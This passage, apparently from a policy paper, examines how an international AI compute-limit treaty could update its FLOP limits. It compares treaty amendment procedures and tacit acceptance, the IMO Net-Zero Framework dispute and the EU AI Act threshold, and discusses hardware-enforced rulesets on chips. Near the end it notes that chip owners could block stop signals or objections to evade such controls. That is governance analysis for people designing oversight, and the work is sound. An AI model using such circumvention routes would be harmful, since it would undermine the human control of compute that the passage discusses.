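| Liability limits in the 1992 oil-pollution protocol | 6 months' circulation, 18 months for objections, then 18 months | 42 months | July 2030 |

The figures for the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention use the ordinary waiting periods, which the parties can shorten. If they gave a Montreal adjustment immediate effect, the only wait would be the six months' notice. The SOLAS figure assumes the shortest acceptance period; with the default period, the change would take 36 months. In 1994 the SOLAS parties agreed that, in exceptional circumstances, a special conference could cut the acceptance period to six months, so a change would take effect about a year after adoption.

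In practice, changes have taken longer than the legal minimum. The 1995 Montreal adjustments took about 14 months, including the notice period, and the recent SOLAS amendment on lifeboat ventilation took at least 25 months. The first of the two proposals to add nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists took almost 20 months, partly because Russia objected. ICAO has the shortest legal minimum of the five, but it planned about five years for its flow-management amendment.

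Express acceptance has no fixed timetable. The approvers in a flexHEG system could all sign the new ruleset on the same day if they agreed to the lower limit, but no deadline would force a decision if they disagreed. Ratification has the same weakness. The Kigali Amendment entered into force 26 months after its adoption, and the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973 never did.

Changing the law would usually take longer than updating the chips, since chips with an update lifetime of three months would all have to replace their old ruleset within that time.

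### The work before a proposal

None of these timetables includes the technical work that comes before a formal proposal. The Montreal Protocol requires the parties to convene their expert panels at least a year before each review of the controls. A year seems reasonable for an AI treaty too, though perhaps optimistic. Adding it would bring the totals to 15 months for an ICAO-style standard, 21 for a technical change like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 24 for an adjustment and 36 for a SOLAS-style amendment.

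Finding out whether the parties could police the lower limit would take part of that year. A site with a thousand H100s draws about one megawatt and can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study estimating that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed ten megawatts, and they infer from it that between 1,325 and 30,000 exceed one megawatt. Under the lower limit, inspectors might therefore have to cover many times as many sites, at least until most chips had guarantee processors.

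Many chips are also hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A government might reasonably want to know more about those chips before accepting a limit that a cluster of a thousand of them could break.

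A long wait would also give developers a reason to rush through large training runs before the lower limit took effect. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about a month for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its owner could complete about two dozen such runs during SOLAS's 24 months. All of them would be legal, and the models would still exist after the limit changed. The parties could prevent this by freezing new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as someone proposed the change, but they would need a procedure for authorising the freeze too.

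### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold over a Montreal adjustment's 12 months and about a hundredfold over SOLAS's 24 months. METR found that public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a hundredfold increase would bring the horizon to well over a year of full-time work, if the trend lasted that long.

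These doublings cannot be converted into FLOP, because METR measures what models can do, mostly on software tasks. Models improve because developers train them with more compute, find better algorithms, and give finished models better tools and more time to work on a problem. The compute used for frontier training has grown more slowly, doubling roughly every six months according to Ansari. A treaty that limited compute would also restrict one source of improvement, so time horizons might not keep growing at the same rate.

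The rate at which algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result is more useful for deciding when to lower the limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use.

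At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. If the parties take longer than this to lower the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, developers will be able to train a model under the new limit that is as capable as the best model the old limit allowed when they started. The table shows how much compute such a model would need on the day the new limit took effect, allowing a year for preparation.

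| Procedure | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard (15 months) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (21 months) | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Montreal adjustment (24 months) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| SOLAS amendment (36 months) | 6.8 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The new limit comes too late to stop the model wherever the figure is below 10²⁴. On the central estimate, an adjustment would be just in time, but a SOLAS amendment would be too late. All four timetables would be fast enough if algorithms improved at the slowest rate in the range, but only ICAO's would be fast enough at the highest rate.

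The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for text prediction. It also covers only the years up to 2023. Still, the table suggests that a one-year difference between procedures can determine whether a tenfold cut achieves anything.

Negotiators could allow for the delay by proposing a lower limit. Under a SOLAS timetable, they would need to set it at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to get the effect they wanted from 10²⁴. But states would probably want strong reasons to believe the forecast before accepting a limit stricter than present evidence justified.

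In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest shortening the technical stage by regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit and giving regulators the power to act quickly on its advice. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and recommend a lower limit whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they would not use such tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests can miss unknown dangers. The treaty could go further and let a formula adjust the limit automatically, but the parties would have to agree on the formula in advance.

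### Whether the default changes how states behave

Tacit acceptance keeps inactive states from holding up a change, but it may also affect how many states accept it. If governments tend to stay with a treaty's default, more of them will be bound by a change when the default is acceptance, even though each is just as free to refuse.

In *Treaty Options* (2013), Galbraith tested this idea by looking at how states responded to optional parts of multilateral treaties. Many treaties let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) settle disputes about their meaning, and states can usually choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. Under some treaties, the court has jurisdiction only over states that opt in. Others apply its jurisdiction automatically but contain a clause that lets states opt out. A third group applies it automatically and has no opt-out clause, so a state that objects has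 to rely on its general right to make a reservation when it joins. Galbraith used a database of treaties to compare the average share of parties that accepted the court's jurisdiction under each arrangement.

*Behavioral International Law and Economics* (2014) reports that, on average, 95 per cent of parties accepted the court's jurisdiction where the right to refuse was only implied, and 80 per cent where the treaty stated it explicitly. Where states had to opt in, 5 per cent did. The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause of this kind, and only the Netherlands had used it, according to Hyvarinen in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*.

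If the parties to an AI treaty behaved the same way, the difference would decide whether a change succeeded at all. With 167 parties, as in SOLAS, a two-thirds requirement means 112 acceptances. An 80 per cent acceptance rate would produce 134, while a 5 per cent rate would produce 8.

Galbraith argues that these results are hard to explain if governments simply weigh benefits and drawbacks. Sending a notice takes very little effort, so a government that wanted to accept the court's jurisdiction should do so under any of the three arrangements. Research showing that individuals tend to keep the default option offers a better explanation. Officials may share this tendency, or may expect their voters and legislators to have it.

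Galbraith also found that states joined human rights treaties' optional protocols, which are separate documents, much more often than they accepted similar commitments through opt-in clauses in the main text. Galbraith attributes this to salience, because a separate document is harder to overlook than a clause near the end of a treaty. If some states insisted on express consent to compute limits, negotiators might therefore do better to put each new limit in its own short document.

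The figures are an unreliable guide to compute limits for two reasons. First, negotiators choose the form of a clause, and they may write an opt-in clause because they know that most governments dislike the ICJ. Some of the gap between 80 and 5 per cent would then reflect that dislike and not the default. Second, the stakes are different. A government that accepts the court's jurisdiction under a technical treaty may never face a case, but a lower compute limit would immediately affect a government with large data centres, which would be much less likely to let the default apply by doing nothing.

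### Two defaults in one treaty

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, applies two defaults to the same change. They can therefore be compared within one treaty, which avoids the problem that different treaties adopt different clauses. When the parties add a chemical to the treaty's lists, most of them have a year from the depositary's notice to refuse, and the listing binds them if they stay silent. But a state could declare, when it joined, that new listings would bind it only once it ratified them. China, India and Australia are among the minority that did so.

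The two groups accept new listings at very different speeds. In May 2009 the parties added nine chemicals, and the listings took effect on 26 August 2010 for the majority, which accepts by staying silent. Few governments in this group refuse listings, so its acceptance rate is close to 100 per cent as soon as the year is over. In the other group, acceptance starts at zero and rises only as each government completes its own procedure. The nine listings took effect for China on 26 March 2014, 43 months after the majority. India's cabinet approved five of the nine in October 2020, more than a decade after their adoption. It also authorised two ministers to ratify future listings of chemicals that India already regulated, which suggests that the government thought its own procedure was partly responsible for the delay.

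A 43-month delay would be far too long for a compute limit, but the opt-in default probably did not cause all of it. States chose to join the slower group. Some have constitutions that require their legislature or cabinet to approve new obligations, and some have large chemical industries and expected to disagree with particular listings. India, for example, has long manufactured DDT, one of the treaty's original chemicals. If the treaty had required these states to opt out, several might have refused each listing until they were ready, much as Finland does at the IMO.

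Self-selection weakens the comparison as evidence about psychology, but it makes the practical lesson for AI clearer. If an AI treaty let each state choose its default, the states with the most chips would have the strongest reasons to choose express acceptance. A limit could then bind nearly all the other parties within a year without affecting the largest data centres.

*Behavioral International Law and Economics* mentions a default rule that could end opt-outs states no longer have a reason to keep. A treaty can require states to renew an opt-out after a certain period and treat failure to renew as acceptance. A government that had objected only to gain time would then be bound once it stopped paying attention, while one with a serious objection could keep renewing its opt-out.

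### The European Union's threshold

The European Union already has a quick procedure for changing a compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which contains the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the European Commission, the EU's executive, "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with technology. A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission makes under powers granted by a law.

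Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. Blocking requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the act takes effect throughout the EU. It can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

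This is a form of tacit acceptance in which a member state can try to persuade the others to block a new figure but cannot exempt itself. If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10²⁴ on 1 January 2027, the threshold could apply from April, or from July if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time. That would be as fast as an ICAO standard and would bind every member.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026, although pressure to do so has been building for well over a year. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief national governments in September on updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision,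 along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published six studies on general-purpose AI, covering training-compute thresholds among other subjects (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

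While the faster procedure for the threshold stayed unused, the EU amended the AI Act itself through ordinary legislation, a much more demanding procedure. The Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The Omnibus was part of a wider simplification of digital rules, and the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from that effort.

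The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Bertuzzi notes a tension between adapting rules to the market and keeping the law predictable, and companies that had prepared for one threshold would have to adjust to another. The European case is also mainly about whether to raise a threshold that triggers extra duties. Delay there means more paperwork for companies, but a delay in lowering the threshold for a prohibition could allow a dangerous model. Still, the case shows that a three-month procedure does not produce quick updates if the body that has to start it is undecided. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by letting its expert panel propose changes directly to the parties, or by requiring a vote on the limit every six months.

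### Which changes can wait

A year or two would be fast enough for many parts of an AI treaty. New requirements for chip design could follow the SOLAS timetable without much harm, since manufacturers would need years to build the new parts and replace older chips anyway. Reporting forms, licensing procedures, inspectors' qualifications and most decisions to raise a limit could also wait. Keeping a limit too strict for another year delays useful work, but the parties can still correct the mistake. Tightening a loose limit may come too late, because a developer may already have trained a dangerous model and others may have copied it.

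Planned reductions in a compute limit are a borderline case. A Montreal adjustment could probably make a tenfold cut in time to matter if the parties started early and allowed for algorithmic progress when choosing the number. The SOLAS timetable would work only with a large safety margin or unusually slow progress.

Security fixes need a different route, because they may have to reach every chip within days and even ICAO's three months would be too long. The parties could authorise a technical body in advance to sign fixes that restore an existing rule without changing it. They would need a similar power to withdraw permission for a model found to be dangerous, or to lower a limit after a sudden advance in algorithms.

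An emergency measure also has to last until the ordinary procedure can replace it. The thirty-day changes in Scher and colleagues' draft make sense because a council of two can confirm them immediately. Under a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, a thirty-day measure would lapse about eleven months before an ordinary adjustment could take effect. The parties would have to let the measure run for at least a year or make the adjustment take effect sooner. Under the ordinary SOLAS procedure, the measure would have to run for two years, and many governments would regard a two-year limit imposed by officials as an ordinary rule change made without their consent.

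## Whether a compute limit can change without fresh consent

Binding adjustments and tacit acceptance both rest on the assumption that a government which has approved a treaty's aims will not mind much how officials update the details. That assumption is safe for rules about fire detectors, but less safe for a compute limit that determines which companies and countries may build the most capable AI. Since 2025, governments at the IMO have been trying to pass a major climate measure through tacit acceptance, which they normally use for technical changes, and many governments have refused to treat the measure as technical.

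### The Net-Zero Framework

The measure would amend MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, whose Annex VI covers air pollution. Under the proposed Net-Zero Framework, each ship would have to keep its fuel's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy below a limit that tightened over time. A ship that exceeded the limit would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on the size of the excess. The money would go into an IMO fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries.

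IMO committees first approve a draft amendment and later adopt it. The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with about 25 abstentions, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, adds that the United States was absent and that many states with strong views abstained. The committee planned to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025. Parties would then have had ten months to object, and the rules would have taken effect six months after that.

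The United States campaigned against adoption over the summer. On 16 October President Trump said the country would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form", S&P Global reported. Delegates from many developing countries called the pressure on their governments "bullying", according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. At the session, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit with express acceptance, which IMO delegates call "explicit acceptance". The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported that Saudi Arabia and other opponents supported the request.

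### The clause that lets the committee choose

The request was lawful because Article 16 of MARPOL allows both tacit and express acceptance. Tacit acceptance is the default for amendments to an annex, but the committee can choose express acceptance when it adopts one. The article sets no special majority for this choice and does not specify which kinds of amendment call for it. ENGINE, a marine fuel news service, reports that 108 states have ratified Annex VI, which gives the following thresholds.

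| | Tacit acceptance | Express acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Fewer than 36 parties object, and the objectors have less than half of the world's tonnage | At least 72 parties accept, and they have at least half of the world's tonnage |
| Deadline | Set by the committee, at least 10 months after adoption | None |
| Entry into force | 6 months after the deadline | 6 months after the condition is met |
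| Effect on a silent party | Binds it | Does not bind it |

Under express acceptance, 37 parties could have stopped the framework by doing nothing. Article 16 also lets any party declare that an annex amendment will bind it only after it expressly approves. The United States could therefore have avoided being bound under either procedure, but switching to express acceptance would have made the rules less likely to bind other parties.

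It would also have disrupted the timetable. BIMCO explains that the draft's fixed dates began soon after the 16 months would have ended. Express acceptance would probably have taken much longer, so some duties might have applied retroactively by the time the framework entered into force. The drafting group's text contained both options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

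The committee never voted on which to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and members voted 57 to 49 for a one-year delay, with 21 abstentions. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*, from the engine industry association CIMAC, reports that China and India voted for the delay, and Japan and South Korea abstained, reversing their earlier support. Greece and Cyprus also abstained after supporting the framework in April.

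Only parties to Annex VI can vote on adopting an amendment to it, and two thirds of those voting must agree. The vote to adjourn needed only a simple majority, and 127 states took part. At least 19 of them helped decide whether to delay an amendment they could not vote on. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring the same voters and the same majority for procedural votes on a compute limit as for votes on the limit itself.

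### Whether mandatory payments belong in the annex

Opponents also argued that the framework did not belong in Annex VI. IMCA (2025), a marine contractors' association, reported that Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Sierra Leone and Venezuela submitted legal objections before the October session, including that the framework was inconsistent with MARPOL. The IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could use MARPOL for the framework if they decided to.

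The argument continued at the committee's meeting in April and May 2026. According to the IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*, the United Arab Emirates called Annex VI a technical instrument and said that the fund needed its own treaty, as the IMO's oil-pollution compensation funds had. The United States said that any agreement on greenhouse gases from shipping was significant enough to require express acceptance. Several other delegations replied that the committee should follow its long-standing practice of using tacit acceptance.

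The Cook Islands supported the framework but, like some of its opponents, thought the fund would need a separate treaty. *Conventional Fuels the Only Winner* (Lasek, 2026) reports that by November 2026 several delegations were arguing that no scheme with mandatory contributions could fit within Annex VI. Lasek points out that this argument gives a state a reason to object whatever the figures are.

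The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It had reserved the last day to resume the extraordinary session, which had the amendments before it and could have voted to adopt them. On the opening day, the IMO extended the ordinary meeting to fill that day, which ruled out a vote (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)). Members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would begin in 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

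The outline is also weaker. Ships would start with a single emissions target instead of two tiers, and their owners could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, rather than pay into the fund. Most countries still supported the original framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying a forced vote could make it harder to agree on guidelines, verification and certification later.

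Under tacit acceptance, supporters would not have had to collect 72 acceptances, but they would still have needed political agreement before adoption. The same would probably be true of a compute limit that the United States or China strongly opposed. Dominguez's concern would apply more strongly to such a limit, since the other parties would depend on those two countries to make the chips and let inspectors in.

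Leaving money out of an AI treaty would remove one objection to updating its limits by tacit acceptance, but states could still disagree about how strict the limits should be. Defenders of tacit acceptance can argue that the fund was the problem. Even the United Arab Emirates wanted work on the fuel standard to continue under Annex VI, and a compute limit is more like a fuel standard than a carbon price. But the opponents also objected to the targets. The United States wanted them based on current market conditions, and others rejected any fixed value for 2040.

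### The emission control area

The same committee had no such trouble with another change to the same annex. At its meeting in April and May 2026, it adopted an amendment making the North-East Atlantic an emission control area, where ships must meet stricter limits on sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 unless enough states object before then, and it will enter into force on 1 September 2027.

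The new area will raise costs for ships from every country, because cleaner fuel and engines are expensive. Russia argued that the area did not meet the criteria and reserved its position, but it did not stop the adoption. Annex VI already contained those criteria and the committee had created such areas before, so the parties had known for years what kind of burden a new area would bring. The new area is also limited to one region, whose coastal states had asked for it, and no money goes to an international fund.

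The committee had meant to adopt the area in October 2025 in the same package as the Net-Zero Framework, so the adjournment delayed both. BIMCO called the uncontroversial amendments in the package "hostage" to the framework. In an AI treaty, a dispute over the compute limit could likewise delay a security fix if both were in the same package.

The 2026 amendments also give states access to data on how much fuel each other's ships use. After Russia asked for a consent requirement, the committee added a clause that lets a state require its express approval before the database identifies its ships. Cyprus and Germany argued that a state that withheld its own data should not see anyone else's. The United States reserved its position, complaining that the clause had appeared too late for proper review. An AI treaty could use a similar clause for reports of training runs, with the reciprocity that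 Cyprus and Germany wanted. Most of an amendment could then take effect by tacit acceptance, while states kept more control over its most sensitive part.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which require governments to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, use a simpler form of tacit acceptance. A change binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time, however many others reject it. The World Health Assembly, made up of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Most parties had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or enter reservations.

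The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July. In a joint statement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments were vaguely worded and could encourage censorship and interfere with national health decisions. They also objected that silence would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. The WHO replied that governments kept control of their own health policies and that it had no power to order lockdowns. Italy was one of the few other states to reject the amendments.

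The amendments entered into force for most of the 196 parties on 19 September 2025. They created a new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", required each state to designate a national authority for the Regulations, and set up a committee on implementation and an arrangement for coordinating finance. The American rejection did not delay the amendments for the other parties, but a compute limit would depend much more on which states had rejected it.

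The American position had changed because a new administration had taken office. The Biden administration joined the consensus in June 2024, and the Trump administration rejected the result 13 months later. A longer period for objections gives officials and legislators more time to study a change, but it also makes an election before the deadline more likely. An AI treaty with a one-year objection period would often face this risk.

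Earlier amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in 2022, relied on tacit acceptance to cut the time for rejecting later changes from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected them and so kept the longer period. New Zealand's incoming government wanted time to test the changes against the national interest. SOLAS, by contrast, requires express acceptance for changes to its amendment procedure. That seems the better model for AI, because missing one notice should not leave a government with less time to answer the next.

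Negotiators also kept the most contentious part of pandemic reform out of the Regulations. They put the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines developed from them, in a separate Pandemic Agreement, which needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Countries could therefore accept changes to alerts and administration by staying silent, but rules that would make them share valuable goods required their express consent.

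### What domestic courts and parliaments do with silent changes

A change that binds a state internationally may have no effect in its own courts. The leading American case is *NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2006. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that industrialised countries had to give up by 2005 under the Montreal Protocol, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which it could newly produce or import up to 7,659. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency had allowed too much new production when American companies still had large stocks, contrary to conditions in the parties' decisions.

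The court ruled that it could not enforce those decisions. The Senate had approved the Protocol, but neither the Senate nor Congress had approved the parties' later decisions. If these automatically became American law, Congress might have handed legislative power to an international body, or the parties might have amended the treaty without the Senate's approval. The judges avoided these constitutional questions by treating the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could pursue through diplomacy.

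The court did not have to rule on adjustments in its 2006 judgment, and they have a stronger legal basis. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol makes adjustments binding on every party, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol as including them. The Act also directs the EPA to speed up the American phase-out if the parties adopt a faster schedule. An adjustment therefore binds American companies through a regulation that Congress has authorised. A company could still argue that Congress cannot promise in advance to follow whatever an international meeting decides, and the 2006 judgment gives that argument some support.

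For a compute limit, Congress could pass a similar law that named the limit, stated its purpose and told an agency to set each new figure by regulation. Without such a law, an American developer could challenge a lower limit in court, and a judge could order the official who held the American signing key not to sign. If the chips needed every approver's signature, that order could stop the new ruleset worldwide.

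British law does the opposite for many shipping rules. Since 2015, section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 has allowed ministers to write regulations that refer to an international instrument as amended from time to time. The Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020 do this for SOLAS's chapter on navigation. If the IMO changes that chapter and the United Kingdom has not objected, the new text can become British law on the day it enters into force, without new regulations or a vote in Parliament. This keeps the law current and means British companies don't face different rules at home and abroad, but a member of Parliament who opposes a change has little opportunity to stop it.

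Australia gives its parliament a larger role. The government normally presents a proposed treaty action, including an amendment that will take effect unless states object, to a Joint Standing Committee on Treaties. Major changes come with a national interest analysis and usually wait 20 sitting days, while minor ones need only a short explanation unless the committee holds an inquiry. The committee can recommend an objection but not require one. If parliament sits for about 65 days a year, 20 sitting days take almost four months on average. That fits within MARPOL's ten months but not the three months that ICAO can allow for disapproval.

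The Australian method seems the best of the three for AI limits, because it lets legislators examine a change without making every country pass a new law. It would work only if the treaty gave legislators enough time, and a major power might still want its legislature to have a binding vote.

### Consent once or consent to each burden

Supporters of the faster procedures argue, as Marciniak does about tacit acceptance, that a state consents to them when it joins the treaty. Joining on those terms can also be an exercise of sovereignty, because the state promises to follow future decisions in return for the same promise from its rivals. A government that demanded a new vote on every change would be asking to keep the benefits of other states' promises while reconsidering its own.

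Opponents reply that consent means less when later burdens are harder to foresee. A legislature that approved a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 could not know what the same treaty might prohibit in 2035, or how much its economy would by then depend on AI. The right to withdraw is little help if the state would lose its supply of chips by leaving. The government that agreed to the procedure may also have lost power long before an important change is adopted.

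In *COPing with Consent* (2002), a study of how treaty parties make rules at their regular meetings, the international lawyer Brunnée argues that the authority of these rules depends on how the parties make them as well as on formal consent. It matters, for example, whether all parties can take part and whether the reasons are open to scrutiny. On this view, an AI limit would be more legitimate if a credible panel had explained why it was necessary and every party had been able to respond. The American complaint about the late text in the IMO's data rules fits this view, because it concerned the process as well as the content.

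In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch examines the pressure to weaken consent when one state's refusal can deprive everyone of a shared benefit, such as a stable climate. Krisch argues that formal treaty law has largely resisted that pressure, but that powerful states have often moved important decisions into informal bodies they can control more easily. Weaker states may then lose more influence than they would under majority voting. If a treaty made compute limits too hard to change, the United States and China might similarly agree on new limits between themselves and press other states to follow.

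Brunnée's approach is persuasive when the parties share a rule's purpose and can roughly predict its effects. Good reasons and open meetings would also help with a compute limit, but they could not make up for a large, unexpected loss of power. A government that believed a new limit would leave it permanently behind a rival would probably resist it, however fair the process.

### Sorting the AI rules by political weight

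A rule that contains a technical number can still redistribute a great deal of power or money, so negotiators need to look at what each kind of change would do.

| Change | Who would mainly bear the cost | Political weight | Consent that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix that restores an existing rule | Developers exploiting the flaw | Low | Authority given in advance to a technical body |
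| Measurement method | Developers whose training methods count for more | Low to high, depending on its effect | Tacit acceptance if the effect is small |
| Addition to or removal from the list of permitted workloads | Rivals of an added model, or users of a removed one | Medium to high | Majority decision under agreed criteria |
| Compute limit | States and companies that the new figure would hold back | High | Tacit acceptance or a binding vote within agreed bounds, and express consent beyond them |

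Security fixes belong at the top only if they do nothing but fix security. A patch that also slowed one manufacturer's chips by 10 per cent, or made every chip report more data, would impose a new burden even if it were called a security fix. The technical body could share each fix with all the approvers' engineers and send it to the ordinary procedure if tests showed a significant loss of speed or any new disclosure of data.

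Changing how operations are counted can have the same effect as changing the limit. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. If the parties decided to count an 8-bit operation as half an operation, the published limit could stay at 10²⁵ FLOP but would allow 2 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations. This would benefit developers who had learned to train well with 8-bit numbers.

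Shipping negotiators are already arguing over similar details of how emissions are counted. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO told the IMO that small differences in the emissions assumed for producing liquefied natural gas would change which gas carriers complied. Saudi Arabia wants to let fuel suppliers use verified figures for their own fuels instead of a common default. An AI treaty could limit such disputes by requiring each new method of counting compute to be tested on past training runs. If the counted FLOP changed by more than, say, 10 per cent, the parties would have to treat the new method as a change to the limit.

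The list of permitted workloads could work like the emission control areas. The parties would write the criteria into the annex at the start and judge each model against them, so later disputes would concern the evidence about one model. Decisions would still be political, because removing a model that one country's hospitals and companies relied on would hurt that country far more than the others. Aarne and Petrie worry about majorities using AI rules against a single state, and removing a model would be an easy way to do that. The affected state should at least get a hearing and, unless the danger was urgent, time to switch to another model.

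Changes to the limit itself matter most, because moving it in either direction alters the balance between states. Assume again that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a country with 1,000 of these chips could train the largest permitted model in about nine and a half months, and one with 100,000 could do it in three days. If the parties raised the limit to 10²⁶, the country with more chips would need 29 days and the other almost eight years. The increase would greatly benefit the leading countries but do little for most parties. A cut to 10²⁴ would have the opposite effect, because the country with fewer chips could train the largest permitted model within a month and much of the leading countries' investment would become less useful.

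The parties could still consent in advance to part of this if they set bounds. Under the 1992 protocol on liability for oil pollution, for example, the liability limits can rise without ratification, but by no more than 6 per cent a year, compounded from 1993, and never to more than three times the original figures. Every legislature that approved the protocol could therefore calculate the largest increase it was accepting. The increase in 2000 was about 50 per cent.

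An AI treaty could let the limit fall by up to a factor of three each year without fresh consent, which would roughly match the estimated progress in algorithms. A limit of 10²⁵ could then fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Cuts within this rate would mostly preserve the level of risk states accepted when they joined. A larger cut would reflect a new judgement about how much risk to tolerate, and governments could reasonably want a say in that. The treaty could also set a floor, such as 10²³, and require express consent to go below it. Increases would need a tighter bound, because the parties could not undo the training of a dangerous model.

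Bounds on how far the limit could move would make advance consent more informed, but the parties would have to agree on them first, and the strongest states might accept only a narrow range. Narrow bounds would also fail if algorithms improved suddenly. If a treaty let the limit fall at most threefold in a year, but the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell tenfold, the parties would need either an emergency power or the express consent that the bounds were meant to make unnecessary.

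## Which opt-outs remain once a chip enforces the rule

Even within agreed bounds, the parties will sometimes adopt a limit that one of them refuses to accept. Depending on the treaty, that state may be able to help block the change, object for itself alone, ask for more time, notify a difference or withdraw. Negotiators wrote these rights for rules that governments apply themselves. If chips apply the rule, each right has a practical effect only if the hardware has a matching function.

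### From silence to a signature

Under tacit acceptance, a state agrees to a change by doing nothing, whereas a flexHEG chip rejects a new ruleset until enough signatures arrive. Rulesets also expire, so a government that stays silent could be legally bound by the new limit while its chips still enforce the old one, and a few months later those chips could stop working.

Programming chips to treat silence as consent would not solve this. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any "stop" signal. They conclude that the only reliable off switch is a licence that lapses unless someone renews it. An owner could presumably block objections too. If chips loosened a limit whenever no objections arrived by a deadline, an owner who wanted the looser limit could disconnect the chips and wait.

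Someone outside the chip therefore has to sign the new ruleset when governments accept it by not objecting. The approvers could promise to do so, but any of them could break the promise. Giving a treaty body, such as the secretariat, its own signing key would be more dependable. When the objection period ended, the body would count the objections, publish the result and, if there were too few to block the change, sign the new ruleset. Petrie and Aarne leave room for this, since different types of update could need different signatures and depend on other conditions. Aarne and Petrie also expect an international body to standardise the hardware, oversee its production and keep a registry of chips. But their approvers are states or blocs, so giving that body a signing key goes beyond their scheme.

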